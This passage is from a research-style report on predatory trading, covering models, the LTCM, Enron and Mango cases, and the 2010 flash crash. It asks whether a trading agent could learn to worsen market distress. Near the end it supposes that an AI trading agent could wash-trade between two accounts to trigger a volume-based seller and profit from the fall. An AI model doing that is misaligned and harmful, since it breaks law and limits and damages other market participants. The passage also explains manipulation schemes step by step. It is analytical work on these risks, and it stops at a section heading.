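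They also examine gathering orders into a single batch auction, where all orders trade at one price, so a predator cannot sell on the way down and buy on the way up. In the two-trader example, the predator would stay out of the auction, the victim would sell its 8 shares at 108, and the predator would then buy its 2 extra shares. The price would overshoot by 2 instead of 10, but the victim would be no better off. It would receive 864, the same as with a predator, because all its shares would now sell at the lowest price. The 32 that the predator gives up would go to the long-term investors.

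### Why traders might leave each other alone

In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, two traders who were equally likely to be predator or victim would gain nothing on average from a truce, because one trader's loss is the other's gain. Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, in *Episodic Liquidity Crises* (2007), changed this by letting the speed of trading affect the price:

P = U + κX + ηY.

Here U is the value that news justifies, X is the large traders' combined holding, and Y is the rate at which they buy, which is negative when they sell. The constant κ measures permanent impact and η measures temporary impact. The victim and the predator both sell fast at first, each trying to get ahead of the other. Later, the predator buys back while the victim is still selling.

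This race costs the two traders money overall, because selling in a hurry lowers the price they both receive. The predator gains between half and four-fifths of what the victim loses, nearer half when permanent impact dominates. If the victim loses $100, the two traders together are at least $20 worse off. Traders who meet repeatedly can both do better by holding back, as long as each believes that preying once would end the arrangement.

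The truce works only if the traders are patient and need help about equally often. When distress is rare, the trader who needs help less often must need it at least half as often as the other, or at least four-fifths as often in markets where temporary impact dominates. A trader with no debt who never has to sell in a hurry gains nothing from the truce and has no reason to keep it.

Cooperation can also break down when a trader has a very large position to sell. The gain from preying grows with the square of that position, while the value of future cooperation stays the same. In Carlin and colleagues' solution, traders cooperate when the position is below some size, prey when it is above it, and then return to cooperating. If position sizes follow a normal distribution and the incentive to cooperate is the weakest that can sustain this arrangement, the cut-off is 1.37 standard deviations,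 so traders would prey on roughly one distressed sale in six. Stronger incentives to cooperate make predation rarer. Traders who meet in several markets can sustain cooperation more easily, but any breakdown affects all of those markets at once.

A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that traders would not prey on a very large forced sale. The same is true of an agent's clean record on small forced sales.

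### When rivals help instead

Traders may also buy from a forced seller without any truce, because buying pays better. *Liquidation in the Face of Adversity* (Schoeneborn and Schied, 2007) uses the same kind of price impact, but the seller must finish by a deadline, such as the end of the day, while its rivals can keep trading afterwards. The rivals can therefore buy the seller's shares cheaply and wait for the price to recover.

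Whether rivals buy or sell at first depends mostly on how much of the price fall is temporary. *Trade execution in illiquid markets* (Schöneborn, 2008) calls a market "elastic" if temporary impact dominates, so that the price rebounds once the selling stops. Rivals buy in such a market. In a "plastic" market, most of the impact is permanent and the price rebounds little, so a lone rival does better by selling early and buying back near the bottom.

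In his formula for a single rival, T₁ is the time the seller has to finish. The rival ends that period holding some of the seller's shares if κT₁/η is below 3 ln 2, about 2.08, and with a short position if it is above. In his example of an elastic market, the ratio is one-third and the rival holds about 21% of the seller's original position at the deadline. In his plastic market, the ratio is 3 and the rival has a short position equal to about 9% of the seller's original position.

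The outcome in a plastic market also depends on the number of rivals. A few rivals prey on the seller, but many rivals compete away the profit from selling early, and buying to profit from the small rebound becomes the better opportunity. The seller can then do better than if nobody had known about the sale, so a seller who suspects that a few rivals have found out may do best to tell everyone.

Carlin and colleagues expect the opposite pattern, with more predation where temporary impact is high, because the truce is harder to sustain there. The disagreement arises largely because their predators must return to their original positions by the time the victim finishes, so none of them can buy the victim's shares and wait for the price to recover. A developer who requires a trading agent to close all its positions every evening imposes a similar deadline, which prevents the agent from earning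 anything from an overnight recovery. If the same agent could hold positions for a few more days, it might find it more profitable to buy from the forced seller.

### Which assumptions carry the result

Predation needs an illiquid market and a shortage of capital. In the two-trader example, the predator's gain is 32λ, so it is proportional to the price impact of a trade. If large traders had unlimited capital, the price would stay at µ whatever the victim did.

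The result depends just as much on the long-term investors being passive. In the example, the price bottoms out at 100, and every large trader knows it will soon be 110. If some of the long-term investors knew that too, they would buy near 100, so the price would fall less and the predator would have to pay more to buy back. Brunnermeier and Pedersen assume these investors cannot tell a forced sale from bad news. That seems reasonable during a sudden fall, but less so when the victim's troubles have been public for a week.

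The predator has to know that the sale is coming. In the model, it learns this for certain and at no cost. A real trader might mistake an informed seller for a forced one, sell alongside it and find that the price never recovers. The trader would then have accepted a low price for a position it meant to keep or, if it had sold short, lost its trading costs.

The theory's exact predictions about timing are less reliable than its account of the general incentive. More recent models let price impact fade gradually, and *Optimal Execution among N Traders with Transient Price Impact* (2025) gives an explicit solution for any number of traders. But *High-Frequency Analysis of a Trading Game with Transient Price Impact* (2025) reports that a standard model of this kind has no equilibrium for traders with arbitrary starting positions unless the costs of the first and last block trades take particular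 values, so whether the theory makes any prediction can depend on small trading costs.

*Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) offers some support for the idea that an openly announced sale can attract help. It studies Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where traders can publicly show that they are splitting a large order into small pieces. These visible orders cost less to carry out than comparable hidden ones, and other traders responded by offering to take the opposite side, more so when the order was larger. But traders who choose to show an order can usually cancel it, so the result may not apply to a fund that has to sell to meet a margin call.

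## When people have profited by worsening distress or shortage

Traders who prey on a forced seller rarely leave a record of it. Hedge funds don't have to publish their short positions, and selling because one expects others to sell is usually legal. Researchers therefore look for trades or profits that predation would explain, and try to rule out other causes. With this method, it is easier to show that traders anticipated a forced sale than that they made it worse.

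A US government inquiry into the October 1987 stock market crash, led by Nicholas Brady, reported that automatic selling by a few institutions had encouraged "aggressive trading-oriented institutions" to sell too. Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote this passage. Later researchers had records of individual trades.

### Trading ahead of Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management lost 44% of its value in August 1998, and its letter telling investors about the loss leaked to the press in early September. The fund had bet against US Treasury bonds, partly by selling futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date). As investors sought safety in Treasuries, bond prices rose sharply and the fund had to buy the futures back. A trader trying to profit from the fund's distress would have bought ahead of it. *Business Week* alleged that Goldman Sachs and other firms dealing with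 the fund traded against it. The fund's founder, John Meriwether, said that the positions the market did not know about recovered quickly and that the ones it knew about caused the trouble.

Cai (2003), in *Was There Front Running During the LTCM Crisis?*, examined more than five million trades from Chicago's Treasury futures pit. The records identify traders and clearing firms only by code, so Cai had to infer which orders were LTCM's. Customers of one clearing firm, coded PI7, bought heavily around the dates of LTCM's two margin calls, and their purchases closely tracked the price. Cai treated these orders as LTCM's, although they include orders from the firm's other customers.

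The pit's market makers bought just before PI7 did. For every 100 contracts that PI7's customers bought, market makers had bought about 15 in the preceding minute and 9 in the minute before that. For other customers, the figure was about 3 in each minute. In the first half of the year, market makers had not traded ahead of PI7. The 29 who carried out PI7's orders, for whom trading ahead would have broken the rules, did not do so even in the crisis. The buying came from some of the 301 who took the other side of its orders and could legally act on what they saw and heard in the pit.

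PI7's orders also moved the price more than usual. Before the fund's rescue, when PI7 bought 1,000 contracts within a minute, the price of a $100,000 contract rose by $9.50 more than it did at other times. For other customers' purchases, the difference was $1.70. *Price discovery in a market under stress* (2005) found that trades in Treasury notes moved prices more on stressful days that autumn, so PI7's orders would probably have had a somewhat larger effect even if no one had traded ahead of them. Market stress doesn't explain why PI7 fared so much worse than other customers.

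In late September, a group of financial institutions put $3.6 billion into the fund. Until then, the market makers who dealt most often with PI7 had made the largest abnormal profits. After the rescue they bought ahead of PI7 even more heavily, and when bond prices turned in October they lost more than they had gained. Cai concludes that the rescue removed the profit because the fund no longer needed to buy. However, the rescue was not the only change at the time, since the Federal Reserve cut interest rates the next day.

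This is good evidence that traders can profit from another's distress for a few weeks, and weaker evidence that they worsened that distress. Many of the market makers bought and then sold to PI7 a minute or two later. That could have raised the price PI7 paid or spread its buying pressure over a longer period. In the journal version, *Trader Exploitation of Order Flow Information During the LTCM Crisis* (2009), Cai replaced "front running" with the more neutral "anticipatory trading".

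### Hedge funds and failing mutual funds

A mutual fund must sell shares when its investors withdraw more money than it has in cash. Outsiders can often predict these sales, because poor performance leads to withdrawals and funds publish their holdings. Chen, Hanson and colleagues (2008), in *Do Hedge Funds Profit From Mutual-Fund Distress?*, cite earlier work in which a hypothetical strategy of shorting the stocks most at risk of forced selling earned about 10% a year using only public information. They investigated whether anyone was actually trading this way.

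"Do Hedge Funds Profit from Mutual-Fund Distress?" counted a mutual fund as distressed if it lost more than 4% of its assets to withdrawals in a month, and compared total distress with hedge fund returns from 1994 to 2006. When distress was one standard deviation higher, hedge funds that traded shares earned about 0.39 percentage points more that month, after adjusting for overall stock market movements. Hedge funds specializing in bonds or global economic trends showed no such gain. Because the gain came in the same month as the distress, it suggests short selling. A fund that bought from the distressed sellers would have profited over the following year and a half, as prices recovered.

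Chen and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial, and their estimate of the gain is very uncertain. They estimate that hedge funds gained 2.75 cents from each extra dollar withdrawn from a distressed fund based on the industry's size in 1997, or almost 17 cents based on its size in 2001.

In the month before a quarter in which distressed funds dumped a stock, short positions in it were 19% larger than normal. The increase was about 32% for small companies, whose shares are harder to sell without moving the price, and close to zero for large ones. Short positions built up over the three to six months before the sales and then shrank. The data don't identify the short sellers.

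Even if the traders were hedge funds, they may not have hurt the mutual funds. Chen and colleagues give the example of a mutual fund that is about to sell 100 shares, which will lower the price from $100 to $98. A hedge fund first shorts 50 shares at $99, then buys them back at $98 while the mutual fund is selling. The hedge fund makes $50, and the mutual fund still gets $98 a share. The public loses, because it pays $99 for shares it could have bought at $98. The mutual fund is hurt only if the early fall to $99 frightens more of its investors into withdrawing, forcing it to sell more than 100 shares. The argument that an agent could learn to deepen crises depends on this extra selling, which the study did not measure.

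### Brokers who may have spread the news

*Brokers and Order Flow Leakage* (Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues, 2018) uses data on individual trades by investment managers and the brokers who handled them. It identifies 385 fire sales between 1999 and 2014, in which a manager sold unusually large amounts of at least ten stocks for five days or more. The sales averaged $377 million. Prices fell by 0.83% over the first five days and recovered within about twenty days, which suggests that the managers sold because they needed cash, not because of bad news about the companies.

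A typical distressed seller used 29 brokers, but only one or two handled enough of its trading in a given stock to notice what was happening. Barbon and colleagues compared the clients of these "aware" brokers with other brokers' clients in the same stock on the same day, so public news about the stock cannot explain the difference. The aware brokers' clients were more likely to sell alongside the distressed manager than to buy from it, and the gap between those two probabilities was 11 to 20 percentage points larger than for other brokers' clients.

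During a fire sale, the best clients of "aware" brokers, meaning those who handled the distressed manager's large orders, earned about 0.25% more and paid their brokers higher commissions. Trades through these brokers cost the distressed manager about 40% more in price impact. The published version (2019) repeats the figures for the clients' profits and the seller's costs. Large orders cost more to trade anyway, so the 40% overstates the effect of predation if the comparison doesn't fully adjust for order size.

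The study infers the leaks from who traded, when and through whom; it did not observe any broker tipping off a client. The best support comes from 2003, when investors withdrew money from 27 fund families caught up in a trading scandal. The withdrawals had nothing to do with the stocks those funds owned, yet clients of the funds' brokers sold the same stocks on the same days. But in the ten days after a fire sale, other managers bought back only 30% to 42% of what they had sold during it, which means that much of their selling was not a quick round trip.

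How often each manager was a victim or a predator also affects whether a truce like the one Carlin and colleagues modelled would hold. More than 60% of the victims suffered only once, while 30% of the predators preyed on more than ten fire sales. A manager who is a victim once in sixteen years has little chance to retaliate, or even to discover which broker talked.

### An oil fund that announced its trades

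Every month, the United States Oil Fund had to sell its expiring oil futures and buy contracts for a later month, and it published the dates on its website. By early 2009 it managed more than $4.2 billion, and its trades sometimes exceeded the whole market's volume during the two minutes that set the day's official price. A trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was very easy to profit from the fund's trades.

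Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues studied twelve of these monthly trades in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades* (2015), using records that identified individual accounts, and found little or no sign of predation. On the announced days, the spread on the expiring contract narrowed slightly, from 1.17 to 1.13 hundredths of a percent, and the number of accounts offering to trade in it rose from 9,698 to 10,470. For the later contract, the number of accounts rose from 860 to 1,416. Some traders sold before the fund did, then bought from it on the day, which spread the selling over a longer period. The fund still paid about 0.25% per trade, or 3% a year. Most of the gap between its share price and the price of oil came from the cost of storing oil.

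To explain why selling ahead of the fund can help it, Bessembinder and colleagues modelled a market in which a trade's price impact fades. If 2% of the remaining impact disappears every second and none of it is permanent, only 30% is left after a minute. A trader who sells a minute ahead of the fund and buys while the fund sells will therefore support the price. A trader who sells a few seconds ahead will hurt the fund, because nearly all of the impact remains. In the expiring oil contract, the temporary impact almost vanished within a minute. The fund also used contracts that let other firms choose when to trade on its behalf, so nobody could predict exactly when it would trade.

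**Fast traders and large orders.** *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2019) examined how ten high-frequency firms traded around 5,910 orders from four institutions in large Swedish stocks, according to Menkveld's 2015 summary. The firms first traded against a large order, which made it cheaper to carry out. Later they changed direction and traded alongside the orders that carried the most information about a stock's value.

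The effect on costs is uncertain. An earlier draft by van Kervel and Menkveld estimated that the institution's cost was 46% lower when the firms took the other side of its order and 169% higher when they traded in the same direction. Obizhaeva (2015), discussing a draft, gave an average cost of 0.074%, falling to 0.045% in the first case and rising to 0.121% in the second, an increase of only about 64%. Informed orders would cost more even without the fast traders, because the price is already moving towards what the institution knows. The study does show that traders can switch from helping a large order to competing with it within hours.

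### Why some sellers get help

| | What others knew | Who could respond | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Capital, 1998 | That it had to buy futures, and signs of each order in the pit | Hundreds of market makers, who usually ended the day with no position | Traders bought ahead of it |
| Fire sales, 1999–2014 | Mostly what one or two brokers saw | Those brokers' clients | Clients were more likely to sell than to buy |
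| Oil fund, 2008–09 | The date and approximate size, but not the exact time | Thousands of accounts | Traders supplied liquidity |

Secrecy gives the advantage to whoever finds out first. The oil fund announced its sale publicly, and traders knew that the sale carried no bad news about oil. Long-Term Capital's troubles were also public, but this did not save it, because the market makers knew its next move a minute before everyone else. Publicity helps if it brings in buyers before somebody with better information can act.

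The number of rivals seems to matter less than the theory suggests, at least when each has little capital. Long-Term Capital faced 437 active market makers, but they were used to holding positions for minutes, not weeks. None of these studies measured idle capital directly. The closest thing to a test is the 1998 rescue, when the profit from trading ahead disappeared after Long-Term Capital received new money. The premise that rivals leave the opportunity in place therefore looks plausible for a secret or urgent sale of a thinly traded asset, but weak for a scheduled sale in a large market.

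### Creating congestion in California's electricity market

The evidence of intent is better for electricity markets, because regulators and prosecutors obtained memos, recordings and guilty pleas. California opened its wholesale market to competition in 1998. By the summer of 2000 supplies were short, and most customers paid fixed rates, so they had no reason to use less when wholesale prices rose.

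A power company can increase its profit by shutting down plants if the shortage raises the price enough. Suppose a company can produce 1,000 megawatt-hours each hour at a cost of $50 per megawatt-hour. At a price of $100, its hourly profit is $50,000. If withholding 200 megawatt-hours raises the price to $140, its profit on the remaining 800 is $72,000. In recordings that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released in 2003, a trader at Reliant Energy described starting a week in June 2000 about $3 million down. The traders turned off almost every plant, prices rose, and they made back $4 million to $5 million. Reliant paid $13.8 million to settle with the regulator.

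Enron, the energy trading company, found a way to profit from congestion on power lines. Its lawyers described the scheme, which traders called Load Shift, in a December 2000 memo that the Commission later published. The state's grid operator charged companies for sending power across a crowded line, and paid those who held rights to use the line but gave them up. With invented numbers, the scheme worked as follows:

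1. Enron bought rights to send power from northern to southern California.
2. It told the operator that its southern customers would need 700 megawatts the next day, when it expected them to need 500, and understated demand in the north by the same amount.
3. The false schedule made the line look overcrowded, so the operator charged everyone using it, say $20 per megawatt-hour.
4. Enron corrected its schedule to 500 megawatts. The operator treated this as relieving congestion and paid Enron for the 200 megawatts of rights it no longer used, or $4,000 an hour.

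Other companies paid the higher charge, although the extra demand never existed. The memo acknowledged that Enron was raising costs for others and put the profit at about $30 million for 2000. That figure may include money the rights would have earned anyway. In October 2002 Timothy Belden, who had run Enron's West Coast trading, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He admitted that false schedules had brought in larger congestion payments than accurate ones would have, and told the court he was trying to maximize Enron's profit.

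The Commission's staff concluded in 2003 that Enron and other companies had broken market rules, but blamed the crisis mainly on a real shortage of power and a badly designed market. The schemes made an existing shortage more expensive. They show that premises 1 and 2 can both hold in a real market, and that rivals may be unable to remove the opportunity quickly. Nobody could build a power plant or transmission line in a few weeks, and competitors could not check Enron's schedules.

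### Rewards for liquidating crypto loans

On some crypto lending services, the software rewards whoever closes out a failing loan. Suppose a borrower deposits 10 units of ether, a cryptocurrency, worth $2,000 each, and borrows $15,000. The service requires the debt to stay below 80% of the collateral's value, so the loan breaches this limit if ether falls below $1,875. Anyone may then act as a liquidator, repaying half of the debt and taking collateral worth 5% more than the repayment. At a price of $1,850, the liquidator pays $7,500, receives ether worth $7,875 and gains $375 before fees. Selling that ether pushes the price down, which may put another loan in breach.

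The reward protects lenders from bad debts, but it also gives traders a motive to push the price down. The loans and their thresholds are often on a public ledger, so a trader can calculate exactly how far the price must fall. A reward of $375 is too small to justify pushing down the price of ether, but a loan 10,000 times as large would offer $3.75 million.

A trader can also limit the cost of failure with a "flash loan", which requires no collateral but must be repaid within the same transaction. If the plan fails, the software cancels the whole transaction and the trader loses little more than a fee. This is close to Brunnermeier and Pedersen's assumption that a failed push costs nothing. The tactic works only if the lending service takes its prices from a market that a single transaction can move, which is why many services use average prices or outside price feeds.

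In November 2022, a trader borrowed large amounts of CRV, the token of the crypto exchange Curve, from the lending service Aave and sold them. Curve's founder had borrowed heavily against his own CRV and would have faced liquidation if the price had fallen far enough. He avoided it by adding collateral, and the price rebounded as other traders bought CRV. Aave's liquidators then closed out the trader's position, leaving the service with about $1.6 million in bad debt. The ledger records the loans and sales, but the trader's aim of forcing the founder's liquidation is an inference.

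The evidence of intent is clearer in a case from the previous month, which involved pushing a price up. Avraham Eisenberg used one account to buy futures on the token of Mango Markets, another lending and trading service, from a second account he controlled. He then bought the token on the exchanges that Mango used for its prices. The price rose more than tenfold, and he borrowed about $110 million of other people's deposits against his paper profit. He publicly called this a highly profitable trading strategy. A jury convicted him in 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict in 2025. The legal dispute was mainly about whether the strategy was a crime, not whether he had meant to move the price.

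On October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices collapsed. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within about a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Most were futures positions, which an exchange's own software closes without an outside liquidator. One trader had opened very large short positions shortly before the announcement and made well over $100 million. The timing might suggest that the trader knew the news in advance, but it isn't evidence that the short positions caused the crash.

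The exchange Binance valued some collateral at the prices on its own order books. USDe, a token meant to be worth $1, fell to about 65 cents there while trading much closer to $1 elsewhere, and customers who had used it as collateral lost their positions. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation. It had already announced that it would switch to a safer method of pricing some collateral tokens a few days later, and some traders alleged that someone had deliberately sold the tokens to exploit the old method before it was replaced. The prices alone are not enough to tell whether this was an attack or a panic in which market makers withdrew. By Binance's own timeline, the wider market hit its low about fifteen minutes before USDe's steepest fall, so the token's fall could have caused later liquidations but not the initial crash.

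## The 2010 flash crash: amplification without a motive to destabilize

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 is far better documented than the fall in USDe, because US regulators could see which account made each trade in the market where the crash began. That afternoon, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within five minutes and recovered most of the loss over the next twenty minutes, with no news to explain either move. Automated trading made the fall much deeper, but it is less clear that any program gained from deepening it or had learned to do so.

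### From 2:32 to 3:08

The crash started in E-mini futures, contracts on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000. The smallest possible price change, a tick, was 0.25 index points, or $12.50 a contract. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, gave the official account that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

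At 2:32 p.m. New York time, when prices were already falling and liquidity was thinning, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. The firm set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes, while a previous sale of this size had taken the firm more than five hours using methods that also took price and time into account.

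The first buyers included high-frequency traders and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling either the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, and these trades carried the selling from the futures market to the stock market. At about 2:41, the high-frequency traders began to sell what they had bought, and the fall accelerated. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but their combined position changed by only about 200 contracts because they were mostly passing the same ones to one another.

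The 9% rule turned this activity into extra selling. If the market trades 50,000 contracts in one minute, a program following the rule tries to sell about 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until volume reaches 100,000 a minute, the program tries to sell about 9,000, even though there are no new buyers who want to hold them.

By 2:45:28, offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level that morning. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the Chicago exchange that runs the market, described a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of just 1,100 contracts. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

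Waddell & Reed's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 as buyers returned and the price recovered. The size of the sale alone therefore cannot explain the fall, which also depended on a shortage of buyers.

Individual stocks kept falling after the pause. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. By 3:08, the E-mini was almost back to where it had started.

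### What the fastest traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined every E-mini trade made during regular stock market hours on May 6 and the three days before. Their data identified the accounts on both sides of each trade and showed which side had accepted a standing offer. The market had no official market makers, so they sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading behavior.

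An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the earlier days, its end-of-day position averaged no more than 5% of its volume, and it stayed close to that position throughout the day. The 16 busiest intermediaries were classed as high-frequency traders, and the rest, nearly 200, as market makers. Accounts that built up a large position over a day were "fundamental" buyers or sellers. Most of the remaining volume came from "opportunistic" traders, a mixed group including arbitrageurs. Intermediaries kept their label on May 6 however they behaved, which made it possible to test whether their behaviour changed.

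The high-frequency traders' combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues calculated that while prices fell, fundamental sellers sold about 84,000 more contracts than they bought, and fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000 more than they sold. Opportunistic traders bought most of the difference.

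On the days before the crash, high-frequency traders tended to buy in the same second that the price rose and sell in the same second that it fell. The published study found no significant change in this pattern during the crash, although it did find a change in the market makers' pattern. The price fell for only about 13 minutes, so the test could have missed a change that was brief or confined to a few accounts.

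The high-frequency traders' usual strategy could still make a fall worse. The 2014 draft gives an example in which bids for only 100 contracts remain at 1,000.00. Fast traders sell to those bidders, then immediately bid at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy back 100 contracts one tick lower and make $1,250. Slower traders get a worse price, and market makers who keep losing this way may hold smaller positions or leave the market.

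On the three earlier days, the 16 high-frequency traders accounted for 55% of the selling that used up the last 100 contracts before a price fell, compared with 34% of such selling overall. On May 6, their share of those last contracts dropped to 39%, while the share of opportunistic traders, who were also racing to sell, rose from 21% to 34%.

The draft concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The published version is more cautious and emphasizes that their trading pattern did not change. Both can be true, because a strategy that does little damage on an ordinary day can do much more when buyers are scarce.

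### Other explanations

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, argue that the fall worsened because arbitrage between markets stopped. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell SPY, which gives futures sellers access to buyers in the stock market. Without arbitrageurs, futures sellers have to rely on futures buyers alone.

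This arbitrage broke down about a minute before the pause and did not recover until around 2:53. Yueshen wrote in *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge) that the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. The two researchers call their evidence suggestive. A shortage of buyers could have caused both the broken arbitrage and the crash.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) found in *The Flash Crash* that orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange kept responding to E-mini trades within about eight milliseconds until the pause, so the connection between the two markets was still working when arbitrage broke down. They suggest that arbitrageurs had reached their position limits after buying futures as prices fell. The response disappeared for about eight minutes after the pause, and the largest price gaps appeared during the recovery, so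 the pause may have done harm as well as good.

**One-sided trading.** Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued that heavily one-sided orders had been driving market makers away for hours before the crash. Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into n blocks of equal volume V and estimates how much of each block came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers:

VPIN = (1/n) Σ |V_buy − V_sell| / V.

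A block of trades with 70% selling and 30% buying scores 0.4. High values suggest that market makers are accumulating unwanted positions, perhaps from better-informed traders. The measure was unusually high before the crash, but Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) found that it peaked only afterwards and that much of its predictive power came from its mechanical link with trading volume. It is better evidence that the market was under strain than of what caused the crash.

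### Navinder Sarao's orders

Prosecutors did find someone who had deliberately tried to push the price down. In April 2015 the US Justice Department brought 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation, against Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, according to Encyclopedia.pub. He had used a program for spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. The program typically offered 2,400 E-minis for sale a few ticks above the best price and moved the orders with the market, so that they looked like heavy selling but rarely traded.

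Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention. Prosecutors put his trading profit on May 6 at about $880,000. They said he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall.

The government's expert argued that such imbalances between offers to sell and offers to buy pushed prices down. Aldrich and colleagues tested this using data from 34 days in 2010 and 2011. They estimated that 2,400 extra contracts on offer at the price levels Sarao used lowered the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.000135 percent, whereas prices fell by about 5 percent in the crash. The effect was also no longer statistically significant when they left out May 6.

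This makes it unlikely that Sarao's orders contributed much to the crash through their usual price impact. It is weaker evidence that they had no effect on the crash, because an average over mostly normal days is a poor guide to a market close to a threshold. Aldrich and colleagues accept that some programs may have reacted to the imbalance by withdrawing, which nobody can rule out without seeing their code. They argue that Sarao could not have foreseen the crash, even if it would not have happened without him.

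Sarao's case is therefore a poor example of an incentive to destabilize. His method relied on small price moves that he could repeat day after day. His intent to deceive other traders doesn't show that he wanted a crash.

### Who gained

| | Result on May 6 | Would a deeper fall have paid more? |
|---|---|---|
| Waddell & Reed | Received far too little for its contracts | No |
| High-frequency traders | Earned more than on the previous days | Only if they could avoid holding contracts as the price fell |
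| Market makers | Lost heavily | No |
| Traders who bought near the low | Gained from the rebound | Yes, if they bought at the bottom |
| Sarao | Made about $880,000 | Depends on what he held at each moment |

Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the crash cost Waddell & Reed between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. The firm's trading program amplified the fall by following a rule that gave it no incentive to cause one.

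High-frequency traders do earn more in an unstable market, because their strategy profits each time the price moves a tick. Prices moved about three times as often on May 6 as on the days before. But these traders did not need a crash to make money. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2011) found that such firms made more than $23 million from E-minis in August 2010, when there was no crash.

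They also stood to lose money from falling prices early in the crash. Once they had bought about 3,000 contracts, each further one-point fall cost them $150,000 until they sold. Selling to avoid further losses would have made sense even if their sales had no effect on the price, so an incentive to destabilize isn't needed to explain their behaviour.

The hedge fund Universa could have had that incentive. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had made a large purchase of put options that afternoon, and suggested that the purchase might have helped start the fall. But Universa's business was protecting clients against crashes, so it normally bought puts, and the purchase alone is not evidence that it meant to cause a crash.

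By 2:45, deepening the fall had become cheap, which supports the second premise. Selling 1,100 contracts over a drop of 12.75 points brings in about $350,000 less than selling them all at the starting price. A trader already short 4,000 contracts would gain $2.55 million from the same drop if they could buy them back near the low. Several traders made the actual sales, and there is no evidence that any of them held such a position.

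The evidence for learning is weakest. Waddell & Reed's program followed a fixed rule and was not trying to maximize profit. The code of the other programs is mostly secret, and some may have been fitted to past data or adjusted after losses. If high-frequency traders had generally learned a special strategy for deepening crashes, their behaviour should have changed once the crash began, and Kirilenko and colleagues found no clear sign that it did. However, they had to combine accounts into groups to protect traders' confidentiality, so their results would not reveal a single account using such a strategy among several thousand opportunistic ones.

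The programs also had little incentive to account for the harm. Waddell & Reed's program had no price limit, and high-frequency traders did not bear other traders' losses. But competition from other buyers left a trader only seconds or minutes to profit from the low. In the 23 minutes after the pause, fundamental buyers bought about 110,000 more contracts than they sold.

A crash like this can happen without any trader seeking one. Aldrich and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simulation with two similar high-frequency traders and a third agent representing everyone else, all following simple rules. Large sales set off a crash when too few ordinary investors remained to trade with the high-frequency traders. The flash crash is therefore strong evidence that automated trading can amplify a sale, but only weak evidence that any program had learned to profit by doing so.

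### What an agent could learn from the day

No study reviewed here trained an agent on the records of May 6 to see whether it would learn to deepen a crash, so what follows is inference. The records contain several possible warning signs, including one-sided selling and a shrinking order book. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) describes another, prices that diverge between exchanges seconds before the crash. The records also show that an agent that sold one E-mini at 2:41 and bought it back at the low would have earned a reward of roughly $2,750.

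The agent could learn from replayed prices to sell when it saw these signs, but not that selling could cause a crash. Once it was trading real money, it might still deepen the falls it predicted, especially if many copies saw the same signs and sold together, which would be herding. One crash is also very little data, so the agent might learn a coincidence, such as the time of day.

An agent could learn more from a simulator in which other traders respond. Suppose the simulator includes a program that sells 9% of recent volume, and the agent controls two accounts. By trading 10,000 contracts back and forth between them, the agent could make the program sell about 900 more without taking on a position. If the agent had sold short beforehand, it would profit when the price fell. Trading with oneself is illegal in US futures markets, but a reward based only on profit would not reflect that.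 An LLM agent might not need the simulator, because the official report explains in plain English how the selling program worked.

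## The March 2020 Treasury crisis and the incentive created by rescues

The flash crash ended in about half an hour, without government help. In March 2020 the market for Treasuries, which are US government bonds, malfunctioned for more than a week, and it recovered only after the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, bought huge quantities of them. Traders who count on such a purchase can take risks they would otherwise avoid, and a large enough trader might gain by making the purchase necessary. Much of the debate about that month concerns hedge funds and a strategy called the cash-futures basis trade.

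### A small profit multiplied by borrowing

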